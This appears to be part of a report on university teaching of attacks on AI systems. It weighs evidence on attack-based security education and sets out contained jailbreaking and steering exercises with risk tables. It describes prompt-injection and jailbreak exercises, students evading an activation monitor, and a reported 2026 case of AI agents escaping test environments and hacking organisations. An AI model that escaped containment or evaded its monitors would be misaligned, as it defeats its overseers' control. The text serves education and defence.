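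Mink treated the practical test as decisive. The attack students led by 0.41 points out of 15 (p = 0.529). If the two courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 53 of every 100 such experiments. Mink concluded that the data slightly favoured attack-based teaching but were too weak to settle the question.

That isn't evidence that the methods are equally good either. Mink's confidence intervals imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.03 points in the attack-based course and 2.25 in the other. The standard error of the difference between the courses is then roughly

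√(2.03²/22 + 2.25²/21) ≈ 0.65,

and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.9 points in favour of defence to 1.7 in favour of attack. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 0.41 points, Mink would have needed more than 400 students in each course. The experiment couldn't even confirm that students who started with more knowledge did better on the practical test. They scored almost a full point higher, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.145).

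Attack students improved more on the written test, gaining about 8.6 points on average, compared with about 5.5 for defence students. Mink didn't test this difference for significance, but judging from the confidence intervals, it might have been significant.

But the defence students had a worse course. Theirs came first, and the computers kept crashing and running out of disk space. Lectures started late, some exercises were cut short, and the lecturers sometimes had no time to go through the answers. The lecturers had fixed much of this by the time they taught the attack students a week later, and by Mink's account they also lectured better the second time. The lectures covered the same material in both courses, so better delivery could explain part of the attack students' lead on a written test. The lecturers also ran the experiment, and Mink already thought well of attack-based teaching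 after several years of doing it.

Another weakness probably had the opposite effect. Mink found it hard to keep attack out of the defence-based course, because administrators use many of the same tools as attackers. Students in both courses cracked passwords and installed malware on their own practice machines, and the exercises on firewalls and web applications were identical. The experiment therefore compared a lot of attack practice with somewhat less. Students in a course with no attacks might have done worse, or they might have had more time for defence.

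The two groups also worked differently in the practical test. Attack students tended to look for hidden malware first, and they found the eavesdropping program earlier and more often. Defence students were quicker to deal with weak passwords and unnecessary network services. This suggests that each group looked first for the problems it knew from its exercises, which is a reason to teach both attack and defence.

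Mink ran a revised version in Mannheim and Aachen in 2008, with the courses more clearly separated and a follow-up questionnaire some weeks later, but hadn't finished analysing the results when the dissertation appeared. In *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (2010), Mink and Greifeneder again reported only "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach".

Others have since made the result sound stronger. Security Journey's *Why an Offensive Approach to Security Training is Effective*, a post promoting such training, credits the 2010 paper with showing that attack training helps people write secure software and solve security problems faster. The paper's abstract mentions neither benefit, and the students in Mink's 2007 experiment were repairing a computer, not writing software. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) makes a narrower claim,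 citing Mink among others, that attack training is an effective way to learn security. That is fair, since scores rose in both courses. But supporters of attack-based teaching need to show that it is more effective than the safer alternative, or at least that it adds something the alternative lacks.

### Motivation and self-rated learning

The best argument that learning to attack produces better defenders is that it may motivate students to keep learning. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (Kranch, 2019) used published lists of core cybersecurity concepts to compare what attack-based and defence-based materials teach. Of the 116 concepts that depended on the teaching method, attack materials covered 103 and defence materials 110, with 97 in common. Kranch, who taught at the US Military Academy, concluded that the two approaches teach much the same content and that the choice should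 depend on which one makes students want to continue. Motivation matters because tools go out of date within a few years, so a defender who stops learning soon becomes less useful.

Kranch thinks defence exercises are discouraging because defenders succeed when nothing happens. In the big American defence contests, students guard a network against professional attackers and usually lose badly. In the 2017 national final of one such contest, every team had at least two of its twelve services knocked out or malfunctioning. Attackers also fail repeatedly, but they expect to, and one success feels like a win. Kranch's undergraduates came nowhere near winning an international contest that year, but they enjoyed breaking into some of the weaker teams' systems.

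This is a convincing criticism of putting beginners up against professionals, but a less convincing one of defence-based teaching, because a teacher can choose an easier opponent. Kranch also didn't test any students, so the paper can't show that those who start with attack stay in the field longer or defend better.

Kranch argues that defenders who learn from checklists tend to protect each machine separately, whereas attackers look for a path from an unimportant machine to an important one. If this is right, people trained in attack should be better at spotting harmless-looking parts of a system that an attacker could use to reach important ones. The same skill would help with AI agents, where the weak point may be a document the agent reads and the damage may come from a tool it can use. Students in Portland State's planted-text exercise follow such a path. But a teacher could also draw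 the path on a whiteboard, and nobody has compared the two teaching methods.

Surveys do find that students like offensive security exercises. Two security courses at the Vienna University of Technology, which together have more than 400 participants a year, are built around hacking puzzles with rankings, badges and hacker pseudonyms. In *Leveraging Competitive Gamification for Sustainable Fun and Profit in Security Education*, Dabrowski, Kammerstetter and colleagues report on a 2015 survey completed by 183 of the 1,079 current and recent students invited. Of the 183, 159 strongly agreed that practical challenges were a good way to learn security, and almost all said the puzzles had given them practical insight into security problems.

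Students who liked the course were probably more likely to reply, and the survey included neither a knowledge test nor a comparison class. Respondents were also much less enthusiastic about competing than about the course overall. The puzzles seem to have appealed to nearly all of them, but the contest only to a minority. Of 181 students, 67 agreed that competing had made them put in more effort, 63 disagreed and the rest were neutral. Only 47 of 180 said they had worked harder to get onto the high-score list.

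Alashwali and Ben-Abdallah's *Design and Evaluation of Competition-based Hacking Exercises* reports similar enthusiasm among students at King Abdulaziz University. In one exercise, two groups each set a deliberately weak password on a shared practice machine and then raced to recover the other's. Each group was both attacker and victim, which is a good way to show why the password was weak. Students rated the exercises as informative, motivating and enjoyable, but this evidence is again self-reported.

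*CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021) surveyed 81 people in industry and 14 in universities about exercises meant to teach programmers to write safer code. Participants liked both purely defensive exercises and those that mixed defence with attack, but rated the defensive ones somewhat higher for raising awareness. This may be because working programmers prefer exercises that resemble their jobs.

Playing the attacker can also change the attitudes of people who do not work in security. In *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues guided 34 office workers through a simulated break-in at a fictional company. The participants got in through outdated software, then worked out an employee's current password from an old one. They took a median of 54 minutes. Afterwards, on a seven-point scale, their average rating of how serious a breach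 would be rose from 4.67 to 5.98, and their average intention to follow security rules rose from 6.13 to 6.44.

Dalgaard and colleagues had no control group, so an hour's talk with a good demonstration might have worked as well. They also measured people's intentions, which can differ greatly from their behaviour. In Mink's experiment, 85 per cent of applicants who joined the courses said protecting their own computer was important, but only about 30 per cent took steps such as encrypting data, installing updates regularly or making backups.

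### Tested knowledge and performance at work

Tests of knowledge are better evidence than ratings, and one small experiment found a large benefit from practice. In *Cyber Security Training 2.0*, Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues randomly assigned 28 people to learn about SQL injection from theory alone or from the same theory plus practical exercises. The theory group gained 2.21 points on average and the practice group gained 5.86, a statistically significant difference.

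A gain of 5.86 points is impossible on the test the paper describes, which has five questions worth one point each. The wider study also taught another kind of web attack, so the scores may combine two tests, but the paper doesn't explain this. The practice group also seems to have had more teaching, since it did the exercises in addition to everything the theory group was taught.

Even if the scores are right, they are evidence that practice helps, but not that the practice has to involve attacking. Both groups could have learned about SQL injection without attacking anything, and a third group that spent its practical time repairing vulnerable programs might have done just as well. Practice made no significant difference on the question that asked people to apply their knowledge to an unfamiliar situation (0.79 points gained against 0.64). That question matters most for AI, because an attack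 that a student practises this year may not work next year. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, since it had only one such question and 28 people.

Performance at work is harder to measure, and there is much less evidence about it. The closest approach is to examine the programs that trained people write. According to *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021), two studies at the University of Maryland found that most teams who put security flaws into their programs did so because they lacked knowledge. Still, education had mixed effects on the flaws that students introduced, probably because knowing about a flaw in general doesn't always help a programmer notice it in their own code under time pressure.

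None of these experiments involved language models, and their results apply only in part. Most of the flaws that Mink planted had a definite fix, such as changing a password or switching off a service. Jailbreaks usually don't, so a defender has to make failures less likely and limit the damage when they happen. Practice at attacking may be more useful for this than it was in Aachen, because defenders can't rely on a list of known faults. But it may also be less useful, because a student can spend weeks finding clever prompts without learning how to build a system that limits the harm they do.

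A university could use existing exercises to test whether learning to attack produces better defenders. One class could attack Portland State's vulnerable database agent while another spent the same time studying and repairing it. Both classes would then protect an unfamiliar agent, and the teachers would count how many attacks got through and how many ordinary requests the agent still answered. Both counts are essential because an agent could block every attack by refusing every request, which would make it useless. If attack practice improved scores by half a standard deviation, about 64 students in each class would usually be enough to detect the improvement. A follow-up a year later would be more informative, preferably using work the graduates had done for an employer.

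### Demand for defenders

There are good signs of demand for the defenders these courses aim to produce, though few employers say how they want people to have learned. The NICE Framework, which the US government uses to describe cybersecurity work, now includes AI security as a competency area. This helps colleges decide what to teach, but the framework doesn't establish what beginners need. Kranch rejected the 2017 edition as a basis for comparing courses because it listed 52 work roles without identifying which suited newcomers or which skills all the roles shared.

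The CyberCorps scholarship, which pays for students' cybersecurity degrees in return for government service, is also turning towards AI. This could increase the supply of graduates trained in the subject, because it gives colleges a reason to teach it and students a job to go to. But many smaller schools lack teachers, and the scholarship can't quickly provide them.

People who audit AI companies could also benefit from this training. An auditor can check documents and procedures without it, but also has to judge whether a company tested its safeguards properly. Someone who has tried to jailbreak a well-protected model is more likely to notice that a company tried only easy attacks or stopped after an hour. This is a good reason for some auditors to have attack experience, but it doesn't mean that every computer science student needs it.

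AI companies already pay for attacks by sponsoring prizes in Gray Swan's contests. Because the companies are spending their own money, this is stronger evidence of demand for attack skill than any framework. The evidence of demand for university courses is weaker, since people can enter the contests without a degree in the subject. Universities can add to attack skill by teaching students to explain why an attack worked and to design defenses that withstand the next one.

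AI security courses can be counted, but nobody has yet published figures on how many of their graduates go into defensive work or how well they do it.

### Defensive uses of work on internals

Skill with a model's internals has a clearer defensive use than skill with jailbreak prompts. Steering adds a direction v to a model's activations h. A simple monitor can use the same direction without changing anything, by measuring how far the activations already point along it:

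s = h · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the earlier example about tone, v was (2, −1), the average formal text was (2, 1) and the average casual text was (0, 2). The formal average scores 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and the casual average scores −2. The unfinished sentence, with activation (1, 1), scores 1. If the monitor raises an alarm above 0.5, halfway between the two average scores, it classes the sentence as formal.

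A developer would care more about a direction for deception than one for formality. The arithmetic would be the same, but it would be hard to tell whether the direction tracks deception or something that often accompanies it, such as talk about secrets. Steering helps test this, because if adding the direction doesn't make the model more deceptive, a monitor that uses it may be measuring the wrong thing. A student who has steered a model and seen the result go wrong is well prepared to ask what a monitor is actually measuring.

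Running a monitor like this requires people who understand activations and can find out when its scores are misleading, whether a model can behave badly without setting off an alarm, and how many false alarms the staff can handle. A monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce 1,000 false alarms per million.

This is a strong argument for teaching steering, but only a weak one for teaching students to remove a model's refusals. Students can learn to find, test and monitor directions by working with tone, sycophancy or a fondness for owls. They would mainly miss practice against someone trying to evade the monitor, which a teacher could add by having one group try to get formal text past another group's detector.

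### If machines do the attacking

Automated testing may replace much of the attack work that universities now train people to do. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an AI agent that beat teams of students to win a capture-the-flag hacking contest, in which competitors break into practice systems to recover hidden pieces of text. The agent's builders used a commercial model and freely available tools, so others could build something similar.

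Attacks on AI models can also be automated, and FAR.AI's tests showed how cheaply automated attacks can break some leading models. A company that can automate its attacks at that price has little reason to pay a recent graduate to write them by hand. It will therefore become harder each year to justify a course by the number of human attackers it trains.

People with attack experience still improved the results in those tests. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, recognise when an automated tester has found 500 versions of the same trick, and change the system without making it useless to honest users. These tasks require an understanding of attacks, and carrying out a few is a plausible way to gain it, just as students learn to do some calculations by hand before leaving them to a computer. It is uncertain how long people will keep this advantage, because the agents are improving.

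Automation also reduces the misuse risk that a jailbreaking class adds, because a would-be attacker could use the same agents without taking the class. If agents become good enough, teaching students to attack by hand will have less effect on both defence and misuse, and teaching them to direct agents will have more.

The first practical problem for teachers is marking. A student could easily complete *Hack Your Grade* by having another model do the arguing, and the A would then show very little about the student. *STRIATUM-CTF* recommends supervised assessment, or marking how students worked rather than whether they succeeded. A teacher could ask a student to explain why one attempt failed and the next worked, which is also closer to what a defender needs to know.

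The same paper suggests using agents as sparring partners that are available at any hour. Defence students could then practise against a live attacker without having to learn to attack. If the teacher could also adjust the agent's strength to suit the class, this would address Kranch's main complaint about defence exercises, that beginners have to face professionals.

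## Containing the exercises

A university can control much of what leaves a class on attacking AI, but not what students remember. The University of Calgary had the same problem when it began teaching students to write viruses in 2003. Aycock and Barker describe the laboratory it built for the course, which much of the antivirus industry had opposed. They argue that technical barriers can't make a laboratory secure on their own, since students can always work somewhere else. They therefore used legal, ethical, social, behavioural and technical safeguards.

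### The Calgary virus laboratory

The legal safeguards came first. The university's lawyers wrote an agreement that every student had to sign. It bound students to the laboratory's rules and limited what they could do with course material, including code they wrote themselves. Students heard about it before the course began, had time to show it to their own lawyers, and could move to another computer science course without penalty if they refused to sign. Roughly the first tenth of the course covered Canadian and US malware law and how countries enforce such laws across borders. A practising lawyer gave a guest lecture.

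About another tenth of the course covered ethics, from general theories to codes of conduct for computer professionals, and included a written assignment. Aycock and Barker thought a university could teach students what society expects of people who handle malware, but shouldn't indoctrinate them. Nobody entered the laboratory until both parts were over.

As a social safeguard, students worked in pairs, and a computer would not start a session until both partners had entered their passwords. Both were responsible for whatever happened in the session. A student who wanted to break the rules needed the partner's help, and a careful partner might also notice an honest mistake. Pairing does little to stop two friends who agree to misbehave.

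The behavioural safeguards were written rules, which Aycock and Barker adapted from those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. People entered one at a time with their own key cards, so the lock recorded everyone. Bright tape on the floor marked a "media line" that no phone, laptop, disk or USB drive could cross, even switched off. Aycock and Barker had first planned to let students bring in disks that would then stay in the room, but dropped the idea after reviewers objected. Printouts stayed in the room, and unwanted ones went through a slot into a locked cabinet. Students could not work on their code anywhere else, and they had to report any accident in writing. Staff followed the same rules, and Aycock deliberately let students see him leave his phone behind the line.

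The technical safeguards began with the room, which had brick walls, one door and no working network sockets. The only cables leaving it carried pictures from two cameras. The students' computers had no usable ports, and their CD drives could read disks but not write them. Viruses ran inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated by a program on a real one. A virus that got out of the simulation would have reached a different operating system, and the laboratory's server used a third system and another kind of processor. Most viruses work on only one kind of system, so this variety made it harder for one to spread.

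Students also had to build a safety mechanism into their malware to stop it from running outside the laboratory's machines or after December 2003. This protected well against accidents but less well against a dishonest student, who could write a second version without it.

Antivirus researchers and an independent outside reviewer examined the plans. Before the laboratory opened, Aycock, who had not set up the machines, looked for ways to misuse them. He checked the settings on every computer and took apart two chosen at random. He found a few minor problems, which the technicians fixed. The university told its cleaners to stay out. During the course, staff inspected the room several times a week and shredded discarded printouts.

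The students' cards stopped working as soon as the last programming assignment was due. Technicians wiped the disks to a Canadian police standard and cleared the printer's memory. The department kept the camera pictures and signed agreements in its safe in case it had to investigate later.

Aycock and Barker admitted that their plan for a malware escape was limited to investigating how it happened. They would have tried to warn antivirus companies, but weren't sure of reaching the right people in time. They also wrote that somebody should try to measure whether the nontechnical safeguards worked. The absence of known escapes can't show whether the ethics lectures or the partners made any difference, because the locked room alone may have prevented escapes, or perhaps no student ever tried to take anything out.

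Aycock used lighter precautions for the 2005 course on spam and spyware. He called its laboratory "medium-security" and the virus laboratory "high-security", because spam and spyware needed no special precautions against programs that copy themselves. The medium-security laboratory still had a locked room, an isolated network and an outside review, and a student who broke its rules failed the course. Students also signed a form, quoted in SC Magazine's *Get a BSc Bachelor of Spam Creation*, acknowledging that misuse could bring "civil and criminal penalties". Matching the precautions to the danger makes sense for AI too, so an exercise with a chatbot that gives out undeserved A's doesn't need a brick-walled room.

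### What can leave an AI class

The University of Calgary promised to wipe its disks at the end of its virus-writing course. Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, asked whether it would also "erase the student's brains", according to InformationWeek's *University Defends Virus-Writing Class*. This objection is more serious for a jailbreaking class, because students can memorise a short prompt.

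Neither the rule on media nor wiping the disks can stop a student from leaving with a memorised prompt. A ban on phones does help with long prompts, which are hard to remember but easy to photograph. The teacher has more control over what the prompt can be used for. If students write it to get a made-up password out of one class application, that wording may be useless once the teacher switches the application off.

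Harmful outputs are easier to contain because most are too long to memorise. A class could treat them as Calgary treated printouts, letting students read them on the laboratory's screens but not copy them, and then destroying them. If an exercise only tests whether the model refuses, students may not need to see the full answer, and the software can cut it off after a few words.

Altered models are the most like computer viruses because they are files. A model with 6.9 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up about 13.8 gigabytes, which is too much to memorise but fits easily on a USB drive. Calgary's closed ports and isolated network would therefore be useful if the model stayed on a university server. They can't help with an assignment like Harvard's Homework Zero if applicants retrain a model on computers they control. A university also can't put an expiry date inside the file, because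 parameters are only numbers that any compatible program can run.

In a steering exercise, students can save the direction they add to the activations. If an activation has 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the direction takes up 8,192 bytes, less than most photographs. A student could email it or recalculate it at home from the same texts. It is therefore almost as hard to contain as a prompt, so the teacher has to choose a direction that would do no harm if it spread outside the class.

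Students who use a hosted model also need an account key, a string of characters that lets a program use the model at the account holder's expense. A student who leaves a key in published code gives strangers access in the university's name. Calgary's expiry date works well for these keys, because the university can cancel them all on the last day of the exercise. It can also give each pair its own key with a low spending limit, so that a leak costs little and staff can tell whose key it was.

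Agents are more dangerous in a class than chatbots because they can act. An agent with a real email account can send real emails, and one that can run commands may delete files unrelated to the exercise. The virtual machine and the isolated network can be used with agents too. Agents escaped leading AI companies' test environments in 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), so a university should test its isolation before each class, preferably using someone who didn't set it up, as Calgary did.

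### Giving students something harmless to attack

Florida Tech did not have students make malware, so it could do without most of Calgary's precautions. Ford and Allen thought isolation could reduce the risk of malware escaping but never remove it. They wrote that building a harmless program that intercepts some of the operating system's work is enough to show how malware hides. Their students also used simulations to study how malware spreads and how well defences stop it. Ford and Allen judged the results good based on examinations, and knew of no incidents. They found the material easy enough to cover this way, but harder to make exciting.

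Contained exercises should be easier to make exciting with language models, because tricking one is fun even when nothing is at stake. *Students hacking LLM prompts* describes an exercise with about 700 students. Each wrote one set of instructions for a model to guard a meaningless secret word, and one message to get the word out of other students' models. The word was the only thing that could leak. The defence won about 97 per cent of the time, though one attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time.

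Students still leave with a skill that might get a real password out of a carelessly built commercial chatbot. Like Hack Your Grade, the exercise also has students attack written instructions rather than refusals the model learned in training. To let them practice on trained refusals, a teacher could use Nikolić and colleagues' method and train a model to refuse questions on a harmless subject. Students would then be jailbreaking in the strict sense, but the answers they got would not be dangerous.

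An Oxford doctoral project planned for 2027 sets out a stricter version for medical research. Rahal, in *Breaking the guardrails*, specifies "synthetic tasks, canary data, and sandboxed tools" instead of real patient records and live clinical systems. Synthetic tasks are invented, and canary data are made-up records that reveal a leak if they turn up where they shouldn't. Sandboxed tools are cut off from real systems, so an agent tricked into deleting a patient's record can't delete a real one.

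Rahal also plans to limit the number of queries an attacker may make and to weight each successful attack by how serious its consequences would be. A class could easily do both. The limit keeps students from trying thousands of prompts, and the weighting discourages them from treating every success as equally impressive.

*Red-Team Your Own LLM API* (2026), a course instruction sheet, describes an exercise that can fit into about an afternoon. Students build a deliberately weak application with a fake key and tools that only print the emails they would have sent and the records they would have deleted. Students try at least 12 attacks, add defences, and repeat every attack to find out which defence stopped it. They then turn each attack that worked into an automatic test that checks whether later changes to the application have brought the weakness back. The marking scheme counts a claim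 to have solved prompt injection as wrong. Students must instead admit that some attacks still get through and show that those attacks can't do any damage.

A teacher who copies this exercise should set a spending limit on the account before anyone starts. The application starts without one, and one of the attacks is meant to make a request cost far more than it should. Although the secret in the exercise is fake, the teacher may still be charged for these requests. The code repository where students keep their attacks should also be private.

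In Portland State's exercise with a planted instruction, the command that Feng and Baker-Robinson publish only fetches the university's home page, but the agent's tool can run other commands, and a curious student may try one. Students would learn nearly the same lesson from a tool that printed commands instead of running them.

### Choosing a model with little to give away

A small model limits the damage if a student ignores the assignment and asks for something dangerous, because it is less likely to give a correct answer. It is also cheap to run on a university's own server, where the university can keep the records. But a prompt that works on a small model may also work on a large one. Students may also overestimate their skill, since small models are often easier to jailbreak.

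A model can also lack knowledge of a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from a model's training data, then trained the model from scratch. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two words from a list, which came to about 8 per cent of the main collection. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They have 6.9 billion parameters and are free to download.

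O'Brien and colleagues removed text on an unwanted subject before training their models, which made the missing knowledge hard to put back. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of that kind of text. A few hundred steps were usually enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models.

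*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training against the unwanted knowledge while the model was still learning everything else, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

These models still have weaknesses that matter in a classroom. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence they tested withstood an attacker who combined supplying it with further training. They filtered out biology but not phishing or malware. They also skipped the usual training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so the basic versions haven't learned to refuse. That makes them a poor choice for practising jailbreaks but a good one for practising steering.

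Students don't need their own copy of a model to practice steering. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, 2024) describes a shared service that runs large open-weight models and lets people study and change their internals. Students send their experiments to the service and get the results back. They could still download the same model elsewhere, but the class would not have given them a copy.

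### Keeping records and deleting the rest

Nobody watched Calgary's cameras live, so they could only show afterwards who had been in the room. Logs of an AI exercise have the same limitation unless someone reads them during the class. They should record who sent each prompt, which model and settings the student used, how the model answered, and which tools an agent tried to use. Students need separate accounts, because nobody can tell who sent a prompt if the whole class shares a password.

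The exercise log can become the most dangerous file in the course, since it may hold every jailbreak that worked, with notes on which were best. Only a few staff should be able to read it, and before the exercise begins, the university should set a date for deleting it. After that date, staff could still keep a record of who took part and what kind of attack each student used, but not the exact wording.

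Deleting an altered model means deleting every copy of it. University computers often make backups automatically, and a student may have saved several versions. Aycock erased the backup tapes as well as the disks after the spam course. An AI course should keep a list of every altered model and where its copies are, or turn off backups wherever the models are stored. If students have worked on their own laptops, the university can ask them to delete the files but can't check that they have.

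The university also needs the plan that Calgary lacked for reporting an escape, including names and telephone numbers. It would contact the model's provider about a jailbreak, and the hosting website about an altered model that someone has posted online.

### A jailbreaking exercise

Suppose 40 students work in pairs. Before the class, the teacher trains a small open-weight chat model to refuse questions about baking, and prepares 30 such questions with known answers. Retraining can affect a model's other refusals, so the teacher checks those too. The model has no tools and runs on a university server with no internet connection. Students reach it through a web page on the laboratory's computers.

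Each pair of students first confirms that the model refuses baking questions, then tries to get it to answer them. Each pair has 100 attempts, so the class can make at most 2,000. When a prompt works, the students send it ten times to see how often it succeeds, since a single success could be luck. They also check the answers, because a model that has stopped refusing may still answer incorrectly.

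In the second half, each pair gets another pair's successful prompts and adds a defence, such as a filter on the model's answers. The students repeat the attacks, then ask the model 20 ordinary questions about gardening. A defence that also blocks these questions is too broad to be useful. Marks depend on how well the students explain what worked and what their defence missed, so a pair whose own attacks all failed can still do well.

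| Risk | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a dangerous answer | Baking as the target, a small model, and a filter for other forbidden subjects | A student may ask for something else, and the filter may miss it |
| A working prompt leaves the room | Students attack a refusal that exists only on this model, and their reports describe the type of attack without its wording | Students remember the prompt, which may work on other models |
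| A student misuses the server | Both partners log in, a limit of 100 attempts, and accounts that expire that evening | Partners may agree to break the rules |
| Someone copies the model | Students can send and receive only text | The server may have a fault, and the original model is public anyway |
| The log becomes a collection of jailbreaks | Two members of staff have access, and they delete the wording after the period for appeals | Staff could copy it first |

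The second row has the most serious remaining risk. A teacher can reduce it by starting with well-known types of attack that providers have had time to deal with, but the exercise would then teach less about finding new weaknesses.

### A steering exercise

In the steering exercise, students can change the tone of one of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues published. The teacher supplies 50 formal letters and 50 casual ones, which students use to calculate a direction for formality. They then have the model continue a half-finished letter at several steering strengths, including zero as the control. Other students, who don't know which strength produced which letter, rate how formal each one is and whether it still makes sense. The ratings should show the class where stronger steering stops helping.

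Next, each pair uses its direction as a monitor that scores how formal a text is. Another pair tries to write a letter that people find formal but the monitor scores as casual. If the monitor only counts long words, the other pair will probably discover this.

Even this exercise carries some risk. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering three small chat models towards harmless goals, such as a particular output format, made them easier to jailbreak. A class could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without intending to. This is another reason to use a model that has little dangerous knowledge, and never to connect the steered version to a public website.

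| Risk | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Steering weakens the model's refusals | A filtered model, no harmful requests in the exercise, and no public access | The model may know about dangerous subjects other than biology |
| Students steer towards something harmful | The server accepts only the teacher's letters for calculating a direction | The same method works on a model at home |
| Files leave the class | The model stays on the server, and staff delete saved directions afterwards | A student can recalculate the direction, though it affects only tone |
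| Someone supplies dangerous text in a prompt | Prompts come from a list of half-finished letters, except when students are testing the monitor | A student may misuse the free-text part, which staff can see in the log |

The steering exercise needs less secrecy than the jailbreaking one. A teacher could publish the letters, the direction and the code, which on their own only make a model sound polite. But a student who understands the code could replace the letters with other texts and run it at home on an unfiltered model, outside the university's server and logs.

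## Codes of conduct, student selection and ethics teaching

How students use an attack they have learned once they are at home depends on their judgement and their fear of punishment. Universities try to influence both with codes of conduct and ethics lessons, and some try to admit only people they trust. There is little evidence that any of these measures changes how students behave, but some take so little effort that a course should include them anyway.

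### What the ACM code requires

Cybersecurity still has no widely accepted code of conduct of its own, according to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, which instead uses the general code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The current version (ACM, 2018), written for students as well as professionals, allows people to use someone else's system only if they reasonably believe the owner would permit it, or have "a compelling belief that it is consistent with the public good". Public access to a system doesn't count as permission to use it.

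A student therefore can't justify attacking a chatbot by pointing out that it is open to the public. The code is less clear about a student who has an account and uses it in a forbidden way. It does require people to follow laws and their organisation's policies, and to try to change a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it.

A student who exposes a weak model without first writing to its provider falls far short of the standard for ACM's public-good exception, even if the student thinks the exposure helps everyone. In ACM's own example, an imaginary hosting company shelters malware and spam, ignores repeated requests to stop, and operates in a country whose laws don't prevent it. Security firms and government bodies then build a worm to destroy the malicious services. ACM accepts this only because other approaches have failed, and wants extra precautions to protect the company's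 honest customers.

ACM's code of ethics says that people who find a weakness have a duty to report any sign of a risk that could cause harm. If the people in charge do nothing, they may have to report it to a higher authority, but they should check the facts first because a mistaken report can also do damage. The code also encourages them to tell the public about vulnerabilities in computer systems, which can conflict with preventing harm. In one of ACM's examples, researchers want to publish software that might help strangers identify people in anonymous medical data. ACM suggests that they consider sharing it only on request and under restricted terms. A student who has built a tool for finding jailbreaks could share it in the same way.

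### Who can enforce the rules

ACM can punish only its members. A complaint normally has to arrive within 180 days of the offence, and the preliminary inquiry alone may take six months. The heaviest penalty is expulsion from the society, but people don't need to be members to jailbreak a model. ACM also tries to keep proceedings confidential, so a punishment may not deter many other people.

Many students wouldn't notice the threat. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill surveyed 63 students in a third-year software engineering course. Only 29 had heard of ACM, and 24 of those knew it had a code.

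A university that discovers misuse can close the student's account the same day, fail the student, or withhold the degree. It can also write the ACM's principles into its course rules, which then apply to every student. However, it can only act on misuse it discovers, and its power over students mostly ends when they graduate.

Severe punishment can also make students hide their mistakes. For *When Good Ninjas Turn Bad* (2012), Cook, Conti and Raymond interviewed security instructors about student misconduct. They expected that there would always be some, and recommended preparing to limit the damage and learn as much as possible from each incident. A course could promise leniency to students who promptly report an accident and keep the heavy penalties for those who conceal one.

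### Pike's case for a professional community

Rules and lectures may matter less to students than the opinion of people they admire. *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking* (Pike, 2013) proposed measures outside the classroom that rely on this influence. Pike worried about students as well as their possible victims, because a student can lose a career over something that seemed harmless at the time. An earlier study by Young and colleagues, which Pike cites, found that hackers understood the consequences of illegal hacking better than college students did.

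Pike asked 206 security professionals at three conferences in the southwestern United States what would help students stay within the law, then sorted their open-ended answers into categories. At least 80 people, or 39 per cent, recommended each of four things: a supportive social group, competitions, recognition, and challenges that grow with a student's skill. Fewer suggested internships, professional meetings and contact with police who deal with computer crime.

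The main mechanism, drawn from research on social identity, is that people tend to move towards their group's view of what is acceptable, so a student whose friends regard illegal hacking as shameful is less likely to try it. Competitions introduce students to such a group and to employers, which gives them more to lose. Public recognition gives them less reason to seek fame through crime, and suitably hard challenges keep them from looking for harder ones elsewhere.

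This is plausible, and it fits the National Crime Agency's finding that the company young offenders kept helped draw some of them further into crime. But it also means the wrong group could make matters worse. Pike cites a news story about two accused members of the hacking group LulzSec who had attended college together. When a university brings together students who like breaking things, someone they respect has to be there to object if one of them suggests something illegal, because the university can't count on good morals to spread on their own.

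Pike's evidence also consists of professional opinion. All 206 people thought universities should teach ethical hacking, but nobody measured whether students with these supports behaved better. The interviews took place at events with talks on competitions and mutual support, which may have given people these ideas, though Pike considered this harmless.

In an AI course, a competition scoreboard that counts successful jailbreaks rewards students for outdoing their classmates' attacks. Awarding points for a clear private report, or for a defence that withstands other people's attacks, gives students the same recognition for something useful.

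### The case for restricting who is taught

Toktam Ramezanifarkhani, who teaches cybersecurity at Kristiania, a Norwegian university college, would rather not teach hacking to bachelor students. She argues in *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students* that they know too little about computer systems and may misunderstand the ethics. She compares this to surgery, which society needs but doesn't teach to first-year students. She is most concerned about a "hacking mindset" that sets people against systems. When she asked some students how ethical hacking differed from penetration testing, in which an organisation hires someone to probe its security, they answered that hacking was cool. She would teach penetration testing while discouraging hacking.

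The comparison with surgery is a good argument for teaching attacks after students have learned how systems work, but not for withholding them from final-year bachelor students. Delay would also do little about students who learned to attack systems at 15. The distinction between hacking and testing is partly a matter of names, since both use many of the same techniques, but a tester has a client who has given permission and expects a report. A jailbreaking course could adopt that arrangement from the first day.

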